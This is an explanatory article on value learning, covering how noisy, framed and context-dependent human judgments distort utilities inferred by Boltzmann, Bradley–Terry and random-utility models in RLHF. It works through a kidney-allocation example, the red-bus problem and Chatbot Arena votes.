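# Modeling Noisy and Context-Dependent Human Judgments in Value Learning

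## What does it mean for a person's judgments to be unstable?

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine could use people's judgments to learn what they value. A value learner is an algorithm that takes in judgments, such as choices and ratings, and assigns each option a number, called its utility, to represent how much a person values it. Machine learning papers usually call this number a reward. Engineers then train a system to bring about options with high utility.

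They use this indirect method because nobody knows how to write human values down as a rule. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares the task to recognising cats in a video. No programmer can specify what a cat looks like, but a program can learn it from labelled pictures. Perhaps a program could also learn from labelled outcomes which outcomes are worth bringing about.

The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human judgments of its answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. The judgments are mostly comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two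 answers to the same prompt. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but unstable judgments are still a problem for them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that direct preference optimization, one of the main newer methods, keeps the same assumption about how utilities produce choices.

The method has also been used outside chatbots. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two fictional patients they would give a single kidney to. They computed one set of scores from the pooled answers and changed the algorithm that matches donors with patients to take the scores into account. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), criticizes this approach for treating a whole society as having "a single static utility function". The follow-up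 focuses on differences between people, but "static" is a strong assumption even for one person.

### Five ways an answer can change

Suppose a survey participant has to choose which of two patients receives a kidney. Patient A has three dependent children and would gain eight years of life from the transplant. Patient B has no children and would gain fourteen. On Monday she picks A. There are at least five ways she could end up picking B at some other time.

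In the simplest form of instability, a person answers the same question differently when it is repeated. She might choose patient A for a kidney one day and patient B on Thursday, given the same facts in the same words. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to make a handful of such choices several times over a number of days, and the answers changed 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. They changed more when each patient had several points in their favour, as one would expect if close calls are the ones that change.

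Adding a third option can also change the answer. Suppose the participant is also offered Patient C, who has three children like A but would gain only three years of life. C is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, who has no children. The participant doesn't pick C, but seeing C may make A look better, so that someone who would have chosen B chooses A instead. The set of options a person sees together is called the menu, and C is called a decoy. Schwartz and Chapman (1999), in *Are More Options Always Better?*, took this idea from research on shoppers and tested it on hospital doctors choosing medicines.

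The evidence on how the number of options affects doctors' choices is mixed. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, gave physicians either two options or the same two plus a third. Family doctors were less likely to prescribe a new medicine when they had two to choose from than when they had one. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* describes another part of the experiment, close to the kidney case, in which neurologists and neurosurgeons decided which patients should go first when operating rooms were scarce. The extra alternative changed their choices too. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, ran an updated version of the medicine scenario, but not the surgery scenario,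 and found that doctors were more likely to choose a new medicine when they had more of them to choose from. Stable judgments could explain this result, since a longer list of decent medicines gives more doctors something they like better than the old plan, but the 1995 result is harder to explain that way.

Third, a person's judgment can change with the wording of the question. The participant could read that B's immune system has a 90 percent chance of accepting the new kidney, or that it has a 10 percent chance of rejecting it. These are the same fact, but the second version may make her less willing to choose B. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite the classic finding that people choose differently when they read about survival rates than when they read about the matching death rates. A frame is a feature of how someone presents a question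 that we assume doesn't change what the person answering it values.

The order in which information is presented is also a form of framing. Patient A may appear on the left or right of the screen, and the number of children may be the first or last line of the description. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists favouring the first answer as a known bias in comparisons of chatbot answers. Keswani and colleagues shuffled both the sides and the lines each time they repeated a question, partly so that people would not recognise it. Order could therefore explain some of the changes they counted between answers to the same question.

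Fifth, the participant may have thought about the question between Monday and Thursday and decided that having children should not earn anyone a kidney. In *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients*, a Dutch study where people talked through their choices between surgical patients, some noticed that a later choice clashed with an earlier one and revised their reasoning. If the participant has changed her mind in this way, Thursday's answer is the better guide to what she values, and a value learner that treated it as a mistake would attribute to her a view she has given up. Keswani and colleagues call such changes "legitimate" and contrast them with changes due to tiredness or a lapse of attention.

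In the data, a legitimate change and a lapse can look exactly the same: A on Monday, B on Thursday.

### Scatter and shift

When a person's judgments are unstable, a value learner should first find out whether the answers scatter around a fixed point or tend to fall on one side of it.

Suppose the participant's values, together with some ordinary wavering, would lead her to pick A 70 percent of the time. If we ask her ten times, she could easily pick A anywhere from five to nine times. If we collect ten thousand answers from people just like her, the share who pick A will very likely be between 69 and 71 percent. Each answer is still affected by wavering, but the wavering goes in both directions and mostly cancels out.

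Now suppose the survey always puts A on the left, and patients on the left are more likely to be picked, so that A wins eight times in ten. This is a shift, a push towards one answer that does not come from the difference in utility. Ten thousand answers will now give a figure very close to 80 percent. More data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error, and with a million answers the researchers would have even less reason to doubt the result.

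Suppose people are pulled towards whichever option is on the left. If a coin flip decides whether A or B goes there, the pull favours each about half the time, and over many answers it looks much more like scatter. So whether an instability counts as scatter or as a shift depends partly on how the researchers set up the survey, even though the pull could be equally strong with or without the coin flip.

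Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for raters whose mood or tiredness affects their answers. If these states are independent of each other and balance out around a stable preference, their effect fades as the number of labels grows. If working conditions keep pushing many raters in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the effect, even when the raters don't influence each other. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, so the size of the effect in real data remains unmeasured there.

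There is some evidence that inconsistency in real human judgments is skewed in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues studied people rating how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. This is hard to explain if inconsistent raters are just noisier versions of everyone else. But it is a difference between people, and it doesn't show that inconsistency lowers any particular person's ratings.

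A change of mind fits neither description well. If the participant picked A all last month and has picked B ever since, there are two fixed points. Averaging them gives an even split, which makes it look as if she can't decide between the patients, though she had a firm view both times.

### Absorbing and misreading

A model absorbs an instability when the utilities it infers are the same as they would have been without it. It misreads the instability when the change in people's answers turns up in the utilities as a preference. (Some papers use the first word in the opposite sense. When Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about a reward model absorbing a bias, they mean that the bias has got into it.)

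Suppose a hospital's survey asks participants to choose between two patients and lists the one who has waited longer first. If participants lean a little towards whoever comes first, a value learner that doesn't account for position will overestimate how much they value waiting time. A doctor who checked the learned values would probably miss the error, because many people do think that waiting should count.

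To account for the pull of the layout, the model would need a term for position. The researchers would also have to shuffle the order for at least some of the questions, because if the patient who has waited longer always comes first, the effects of position and waiting time can't be separated, however much data there is. In general, a model needs a way to represent the instability, and data in which the cause of the instability varies separately from the things people care about.

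Ordinary RLHF data often has only one label per pair of answers, so nobody can tell whether the same rater would have chosen differently the next day or with the answers shown in the opposite order. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the standard pipeline treats one label as enough because it assumes that different framings and contexts are interchangeable.

In the commonly used Bradley–Terry and Boltzmann models, people sometimes pick the option with lower utility, and do so more often when the two options are close. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that the usual version treats every departure from a person's values as random noise of this kind, while many departures come from biases in a known direction. They use a language model to estimate how likely each answer is to reflect a bias, and give the suspect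 answers less weight. This seems sensible for their data, which consists of questions about probability, sunk costs and the like, where there is a better answer and a typical mistake. It's less clear how the language model should treat the kidney example, where a participant who favours the parent of three could be showing a bias or a value.

Misreadings matter more once a system starts optimising. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that raters lean slightly towards longer answers and that RLHF greatly amplifies this lean. A small error in the utilities stays small if they are only used to describe the raters. But a language model trained to get high rewards will produce more of whatever the reward model overrates, and adding length is easy. Two methods for making rewards less dependent on length also made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices, especially on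 prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Apparently some of the taste for length was a real preference, and the methods removed it as if it were an instability.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer noise models exist, with separate settings for each rater and each question, but they argue that every such model assumes there is an underlying preference to recover. Some answers are non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no view and answers because the survey requires it, so even a better noise model would have no preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many everyday comparisons, where one answer is plainly better, are probably fine as they are.

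### Why a value learner asks about unfamiliar cases

Asking only questions that people find easy might avoid the worst of this, but the answers may not give the value learner the information it needs.

Soares illustrates this with an old parable about a program that learned to find tanks in photographs of woods. It did very well on the original pictures and badly on new ones. The original pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and the ones without came from a sunny day, so the program had learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. "There is a tank" and "the picture is dark" both fitted every example it had.

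The same can happen with the kidney. Suppose the survey also gives each patient's age, and that in every pair the younger patient has more years of life to gain. Then the answers fit equally well with the hypothesis that people want to save as many years of life as possible and the hypothesis that people favour the young. A thousand more pairs of the same sort won't separate the two, but a pair that breaks the pattern would, such as a 30-year-old with another illness who would gain five years and a healthy 65-year-old who would gain fifteen. To see how far the first hypothesis holds, the learner might have to ask about a case that has never occurred in any hospital, like a treatment that would give the 65-year-old another sixty years.

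*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a general procedure. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, finds or invents a case on which they give different answers, asks a person about it, and drops the hypotheses that don't match the person's answer. Choosing the cases well is an unsolved problem. Soares imagines a learner that spends a week asking about wind patterns and asks whether people need to have brains only after its programmers have lost interest.

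If the system only met ordinary patients, it could leave the question open, since both hypotheses recommend the same thing for them. Soares is concerned about more capable systems, which would find options that nobody considered when collecting the data. A system whose goal omits something will often push that thing to an extreme, so the choice of hypothesis matters in far-fetched cases.

These are also the cases where people's answers are likely to be least stable. Few people have a view on sixty extra years for a 65-year-old. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people faced with a new kind of case form a judgment on the spot from whichever considerations come to mind, and that such answers partly reflect what they value but don't carry over well to other settings. The wording of the question can affect which considerations come to mind. Asking many people will average out the random variation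 in their answers to that question, but it won't remove a bias caused by the wording. The value learner could then become very confident in the wrong hypothesis, and none of the thousands of ordinary answers would contradict it.

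## How do random-utility and Boltzmann models turn noisy answers into values?

A value learner that drops every hypothesis contradicted by an answer will drop the true one as soon as someone gives an answer that doesn't match what they value. Suppose the hypotheses are "she puts patient A first" and "she puts patient B first", and the participant picks B once when she is tired. The learner drops the first hypothesis, even if it is true and she picks A the next nine times.

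A model of noise lets the learner treat each answer as evidence rather than proof. Suppose a person would pick A over B 73 percent of the time if the first of two hypotheses about her values were true, and 27 percent of the time if the second were. Each A then multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 2.7, and each B divides them by 2.7. If the learner starts with even odds and sees seven As and three Bs, it ends with odds of more than 50 to 1 in favour of the first.

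In random-utility and Boltzmann models, the chance of each answer, such as 73 percent, depends on the utility gap, which is the difference in utility between the two options.

### Utility plus error

In a random-utility model, each option has a fixed utility u and a random error e that changes from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. She picks A if u(A) + e(A) is greater than u(B) + e(B), or in other words if

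e(B) − e(A) < u(A) − u(B).

So the chance of picking A is the chance that the difference between the two errors is smaller than the utility gap. To calculate it, we have to assume a distribution for the errors.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed in 1927 that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. He was interested in judgments such as which of two weights feels heavier. In the simplest version of his model the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation s. The difference between them is then also normal, with standard deviation s√2, which gives

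P(A) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (s√2) ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Statisticians call this the probit model. If the gap is zero, A wins half the time, and if the gap is as large as s√2, A wins 84 percent of the time.

With three or more options, normal errors give no simple formula for the chance that one total exceeds all the others. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is why economists usually assume a Gumbel distribution for the errors, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail. They call the assumption restrictive, but it saves a great deal of computation.

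Gumbel errors give a simple formula for choice probabilities, which can be derived by treating the choice as a race. If e is a standard Gumbel error, then exp(−e) is exponentially distributed, like the waiting time for a click on a Geiger counter. If each option has a waiting time of exp(−u − e), where u is its utility, then the option with the highest total u + e has the shortest wait, and each option clicks at an average rate of exp(u). When the waiting times are independent, the chance that an option clicks first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The chance of choosing A is therefore exp(u(A)) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all the options.

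If the errors are more or less spread out than this, we divide every utility by their scale σ. Writing β for 1/σ, we get

P(A) = exp(βu(A)) / [exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B)) + …].

Machine learning researchers call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. It is also known as the Boltzmann model. The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its utility. The slope β is often called the rationality parameter. When β is large, the person almost always picks the option with the highest utility, even if the difference is small, and when β is zero the person picks at random.

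With only two options, A and B, the log-odds of choosing A equal β times the utility gap between them. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

For pairs, it makes little difference whether the errors are normal or Gumbel. If we match the scales well, the predicted choice probabilities never differ by much more than one percentage point. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption of a fixed shape and trains a reward model to learn a distribution of scores for each chatbot answer. This distribution can have two peaks if raters disagree about the answer.

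Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced their model in 1952 without assuming Gumbel errors. They gave each item a positive strength and set the chance that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from a rule known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options never depend on what else is on the menu. It follows that each option has a fixed number to which its choice probability is proportional. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden used the Gumbel distribution to connect Luce's formula to random utility.

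### The maximum-entropy argument

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the Boltzmann model without assuming any particular errors. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people often settle for an option that is good enough. They then ask how often we should assume a person picks each option if her choices fall short of the best one by a certain amount of utility on average.

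Suppose a person chooses among three options with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and her choices fall short of the best option by 0.21 on average. She could be choosing the best option 79 percent of the time and the worst 21 percent, or the best 58 percent of the time and the middle one 42 percent. Each pattern rules out one of the two possible mistakes, and we have no evidence for doing so. Jeon and colleagues pick the pattern with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out one that still has the right average. This gives the Boltzmann model, here with β = 2 and probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

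The size of the shortfall determines β. As the shortfall shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. β is zero if the person does only as well as picking at random, and negative if she does worse.

This argument is less useful for comparisons of two options, which make up most RLHF data. With two options, the average loss already determines how often she picks the worse one, so there is no need to appeal to entropy. When a value learner fits the model to many pairs, the main assumption is that β is the same for all of them, which the argument doesn't establish. Someone who accepted an average loss of 0.13 on every question would have a β of about 2 where the gap in value between the options was 0.5, and about 0.9 where it was 0.3.

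The same formula can also mean different things. In the economists' version, according to Rawat and Rust, the error is something the person knows about and the researcher doesn't, so she always picks the option she considers best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares this with the machine learning version, in which the person gets a bonus for the entropy of her choices. Both versions lead to the softmax. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. On the satisficing account, a person who chooses the option with lower utility has simply fallen short of the best choice.

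A value learner gets the same utilities under each of these readings, but which one is right affects whether the researchers should change the model. If the kidney participant picks B against the model's prediction, she may have noticed a good reason that the model leaves out, and the researchers should add it. If she made a mistake, they should keep the mistake out of the model.

### From economics to chatbots

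McFadden's model dealt with single choices. In 1987 John Rust extended it to sequences of decisions, such as when to replace an engine, in which each decision affects a person's later options. Artificial intelligence researchers reached the same problem independently. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's goals from their actions. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this early work implicitly assumed people act optimally. Later versions allowed for mistakes, usually with the Boltzmann model.

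By then, economists and AI researchers had arrived at nearly the same mathematics. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how Gumbel errors and the machine learning formulation both lead to behaviour that is a softmax of the long-run value of each action. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps. Its researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

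Jeon and colleagues show that the model can cover many kinds of behaviour if we treat each as a choice from a list of options. When someone compares two robot movements, the list contains those two movements. When someone demonstrates a movement, it contains every movement they could have made. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the person could have let it carry on. For demonstrations and switching off, the learner has to guess the options, and a wrong guess can lead to wrong utilities.

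Reward models for chatbots use the version for pairs. In a simple one described by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of them. To find the weights, developers subtract the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's list and run a logistic regression on the differences. In practice they usually train the whole network at once, but the formula linking rewards to choices is the same. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies this formula as the binary logit model that economists already used, and traces it from McFadden to direct preference optimization.

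### What 73 answers out of 100 tell the learner

Suppose researchers ask for 100 judgments between patients A and B, and 73 favour A. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is about 1.0. The standard error of the log-odds is √(1/73 + 1/27), or about 0.225, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.44.

If β is 2, the utility gap is half the log-odds, so our best estimate is 0.5, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.72. This calculation treats the 100 answers as independent. If they came from ten people who each answered ten times, the interval should probably be wider.

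We could not have learned from the answers that β is 2. If β were 1, the gap would be 1, and if β were 4, the gap would be 0.25. All three values of β fit the data equally well, and would still do so with a million answers. In statistical terms, the product of β and the gap is identified, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it, but β and the gap are not identified separately. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a local version of this result, showing that each answer carries information about the product but none that would separate β from the gap.

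Doubling all the utilities and halving β doesn't change the model's predictions. For one person answering one kind of question, this matters little, because researchers can set β to 1 and treat the units of utility as a convention. It matters more when the learner compares people. If two participants both choose A 73 percent of the time, one may still care twice as much as the other about the difference between the patients but answer half as consistently. The learner would need other evidence about one of these quantities, such as answers to questions where the difference in utility is already known.

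The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary. If we add 10 to every patient's utility, the gaps and the choice probabilities stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of how good an answer is. We can interpret a score of 3 only by comparing it with the scores of other answers.

Groups of options that are never compared with each other can have different zero points. Suppose a hospital asks people to compare kidney patients with each other and liver patients with each other, but never a kidney patient with a liver patient. Adding 10 to every liver patient's utility would fit the answers just as well, so the hospital can't use the utilities to decide which group to spend money on. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a single shared scale, that the comparisons must be strongly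 connected. This means that a chain of wins must lead from each patient to every other patient. If A beat every other patient every time, no chain would lead from the others back to A, and the best-fitting utility for A would be infinite.

Rawat illustrates the problem with a manager who can keep or replace an engine. Keeping it is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it is worth −0.5 in both cases. He then recovers the utilities by the method behind direct preference optimization, which determines only the differences between options in the same situation. The recovered values for keeping and replacing are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The gaps between keeping and replacing are correct, at 1.5 and 0.7. But across situations, the recovered values wrongly rank keeping a high-mileage engine slightly above keeping a low-mileage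 one.

For one-off choices, researchers can solve this by setting the utility of one option in each connected group to zero. Doing the same for sequences of decisions is riskier. Rawat and Rust show that fixing the utility of a reference action at the wrong value can produce a model that fits past behaviour perfectly but mispredicts what people will do when their circumstances change.

### Lapses

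People sometimes press the wrong key or answer without reading the question. The Boltzmann model handles these errors badly because it assumes that mistakes become extremely rare as the utility gap grows.

Suppose participants answer 100 questions in which one patient would gain two more years of life than the other, and 100 in which the difference is twenty years. The learner assumes that the log-odds of choosing the patient who would gain more rise by a fixed weight for each extra year. If participants choose that patient in 73 of the two-year questions and all 100 of the twenty-year questions, the best-fitting weight is about 0.50.

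Now suppose that one participant slips on a twenty-year question. With a weight of 0.50, the model gives such an answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so this one answer out of 200 lowers the best-fitting weight to 0.31. That cuts the apparent value of a year of life by more than a third. The model now predicts that only 65 percent of answers to the two-year questions will favour the patient who gains more, although 73 percent did.

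Psychologists often deal with this by adding a lapse term. They assume that with some small probability λ the person answers at random, whatever the options are:

P(A) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × (the Boltzmann probability of A).

If the lapse rate λ is 2 percent and half of the lapses land on the wrong option, we should expect about one wrong answer in a hundred easy questions. The best-fitting weight then returns to about 0.51.

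The lapse term that gives this protection keeps agreement from rising much above 99 percent, however large the utility gap, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the size of the gap from very easy questions. It also makes it easy to ignore the participant who chose the patient with less to gain, even though she may have had a reason.

### Slope and shift

These models can recover values from noisy answers if the formula is right and three conditions hold. First, the errors must be independent across options, which they may not be if two options are so similar that the same things affect both. Second, β must be the same for every question, although some differences are harder to notice than others. Third, the errors can't consistently favor one answer. More answers then bring the estimated gaps in value closer to the true ones, up to the choice of units.

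To see what happens when the third condition fails, we need a slightly more general equation:

log-odds = β × utility gap + shift.

The Boltzmann model for pairs is the special case in which the shift is always zero. Xing derives an equation of this form from the theory of rational inattention, which assumes that learning about the options takes effort. In that derivation, β is high when information is easy to get, and the shift reflects which option the person favored before learning more. He then uses the equation more loosely, letting the shift also include the effects of order and format.

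Suppose that the true gap between A and B is 0.3 and that β is 2. Without any shift, the log-odds would be 0.6 and A would get about 65 percent of the answers. But the survey always lists A first, and this adds a shift of 0.4. The log-odds are now 1.0 and A gets 73 percent, as in the worked example. A learner that knows β but leaves out the shift will typically find the following:

| Number of answers | Estimated gap | 95 percent interval | True gap |
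|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.498 to 0.502 | 0.30 |

With 100 answers, the interval is wide enough to include the true gap, but from about 125 answers on, it typically isn't. More answers narrow the interval around an estimate that is two-thirds too high because the learner has counted the bias toward the first position as part of A's value.

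Showing the patients in both orders would reveal the mistake. When B comes first, the shift lowers A's log-odds to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and A gets 55 percent of the answers. The average of 1.0 and 0.2 is 0.6, which is β times the true gap, and half their difference is 0.4, which is the shift. A few thousand answers split between the two orders are enough for a good estimate.

A shift is harder to detect when it belongs to the option itself. Xing gives the example of raters who lean towards answers in a familiar format. If every answer has a fixed bonus for its format, the shift in each comparison is the difference between two bonuses. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the choices perfectly, so no test of fit could detect the shift. The fitted utility of each answer is β times its true utility plus its bonus. If the worse answer's bonus exceeds the better answer's by enough, the model will rank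 the worse answer first.

Researchers could rewrite the same answer in both formats and ask raters to compare the two versions. This would measure the bonus, but they would still have to decide whether it is a bias or whether people actually value a familiar format. Xing also proves that if the shifts can take any values, any set of utilities can be made to fit the choices. So a value learner has to assume something about which influences on an answer count as value, and it can't check this assumption from choices alone.

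## What goes wrong when errors are shared between similar options?

The Boltzmann model assumes that errors are independent, which is hard to believe when options resemble each other. If a participant in the kidney survey has just visited a friend with young children, she will probably favor every parent in the survey more than usual that day, not just patient A.

Independent Gumbel errors also commit the model to Luce's rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For any two menus that both contain A and B,

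P(A) / P(B) on the first menu = P(A) / P(B) on the second menu.

The softmax obeys this rule because all its probabilities have the same denominator. Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the denominators and leaves exp(β(u(A) − u(B))), which doesn't depend on any other option. A new option must therefore take the same fraction of choices from every existing option. Train (2012) points out in *GEV* that this can be reasonable if the model already includes everything that makes some options alike, so that only random noise is left over, but researchers often can't include everything.

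### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the rule in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers replaced the recordings with buses.

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical red bus. Under the softmax, the three options have equal utility, so each gets a third of the commuters, and the share who drive falls from 50 to 33 percent. But a second bus colour gives drivers no reason to switch. The sensible prediction, which Blavatskyy (2023) gives in describing the example, is that 50 percent still drive and the bus riders split evenly, with 25 percent on each bus.

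The softmax gets this wrong because it treats the red bus's error as independent of the blue bus's, so the red bus can beat the car even when the blue bus doesn't. In reality, rain or a late start affects both buses in the same way, so on a morning when the car beats the blue bus, it beats the red bus too.

Chatbot answers often resemble the two buses, since the same answer can be worded in many ways. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that this can make a value learner rank options in the wrong order. To adapt their thought experiment to the kidney survey, suppose 60 percent of participants favour parents and 40 percent favour whoever would gain the most years. The survey shows two almost identical parents and one patient without children who would gain more years than either. The parents split their supporters and get 30 percent each, while the third patient gets 40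 percent. To fit these shares, the softmax has to give the highest utility to the patient without children, although most participants would choose either parent over him. If the survey had shown him with only one of the parents, the parent would have won 60 to 40 and the learner would have ranked them correctly.

Xu and colleagues also produced this reversal in a trained reward model. They collected answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, some from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and some from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. GPT-4 also served as the rater, and it chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs agreed with the rater in about 70 percent of test cases, but one trained on menus of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did worse than chance. The three GPT-4 answers split 70 percent of the choices, so each got about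 23 percent, less than the 30 percent that went to the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used one prompt and no human raters, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are, but the arithmetic would be the same with people.

A language model that already gives good answers makes the problem worse, because it fills the menu with near-copies of the answer people like. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for this, assuming that people don't mind which answer of their favourite kind they get. If 80 percent of the model's answers are of the popular kind, that kind needs the support of about 66 percent of people to get the higher reward when each menu contains four answers, but only a bare majority when each contains two.

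Some training methods can fail even when people compare only two answers at a time. One such method adjusts the language model until the ratio of its probabilities for two answers matches the odds that people choose one over the other. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a short idea with 10 possible wordings to a long one with 100. Each wording of the short idea then gets one and a half times the probability of each wording of the long idea. But the long idea has ten times as many wordings, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13 percent of the time.

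### Models that let errors be shared

Economists have several ways to relax the rule within a random-utility model.

The correlated probit uses normally distributed errors and allows a correlation ρ between the errors of any two options. Suppose the car and the two buses have equal utility and equally spread errors, and only the buses' errors are correlated. The car's share then rises from 33 percent when ρ is 0 to 38 percent at 0.5, 45 percent at 0.9 and 50 percent at 1. The drawback is that 100 options require estimating 5,150 utilities, variances and correlations, compared with 100 utilities for the softmax, although a few of the 5,150 only set the zero point and the units.

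The nested logit sorts similar options into groups called nests. We can picture a commuter who first decides between the car and the bus, and then between the red bus and the blue one. Each nest has a parameter λ, and *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* describes 1 − λ as a measure of how correlated the errors within the nest are. If the three options have equal utility, the two buses together get a share of

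2^λ / (1 + 2^λ).

This is two-thirds when λ is 1, as in the softmax, and approaches one-half as λ approaches 0. The odds between the two buses still don't depend on whether the car is available, but the odds between the car and the blue bus now depend on whether there is a red bus. Unlike the probit, the nested logit has simple formulas, but researchers need to know which options belong together.

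In the mixed logit, each person follows the softmax with their own utilities, and the model averages over the population. Suppose the log-odds of driving are 3 for half of the commuters and −3 for the other half, so that with one bus the car gets 50 percent overall. After the red bus arrives, the car's share falls only to 47 percent, because most drivers keep driving and the bus riders split between the two buses. The town's overall shares therefore violate the independence rule even though each commuter follows it.

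In the last example, the shared errors are really differences in what people value. The same proportions could come from a town where everyone drives on some days and takes the bus on others, depending on the weather. A value learner can't tell these towns apart with one answer from each person; it needs answers from the same people on several days. In the first town it should learn two sets of values, and in the second it should learn one set and treat the weather as noise or a missing part of the model.

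### How shared errors sharpen a comparison

Shared errors also change the answers to pairwise comparisons, which make up most RLHF data, even though a pair has no third option to split the vote.

In the probit model from the previous section, each error had a standard deviation of s. If the errors of A and B have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2s²(1 − ρ).

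The part that A and B share cancels out, so the difference is less noisy when ρ is high. The chance of picking A becomes

P(A) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (s√(2(1 − ρ))) ).

Compared with a pair whose errors have a correlation of ρ₀, this pair responds to the same utility gap as if its slope were multiplied by

√((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

Suppose the gap is half of s√2. If the errors are independent, people pick the better option 69 percent of the time. If ρ is 0.75, the multiplier is 2 and they pick it 84 percent of the time. A value learner that assumed independence would use the 84 percent to estimate a gap twice the true size.

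An extreme case is a patient A+ who is exactly like A except that he would gain one more month of life. Nearly everyone will choose A+ over A, because the two differ in nothing else. But the extra month hardly matters in a comparison with patient B, so perhaps 51 percent choose A+ over B, where 50 percent chose A over B. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit all three results. It assumes that log-odds add up along a chain, so from the two comparisons with B it predicts that 51 percent will choose A+ over A. If the learner sees only the comparison between A+ and A, it will instead assign an enormous value to a month of life.

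### Votes on related chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the chatbots by their scores. Many of the chatbots are near-copies of each other, so the differences between their scores should understate how lopsided the votes between them are.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they sorted the pairs of chatbots by lineage. The two chatbots in a pair could be versions of one model (such as GPT-4 from March and from June 2023), different sizes from one generation, different generations from the same lab, or unrelated. They then estimated a multiplier on the slope for each kind of related pair, with unrelated pairs set to 1.

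Leaving out ties, they found multipliers of 1.37 for versions (95 percent interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70 percent into 76 percent. For example, the results of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B against other chatbots imply that the 70B model should win 60.3 percent of the votes between them, but it won 64.7 percent of the 7,797 votes that weren't ties.

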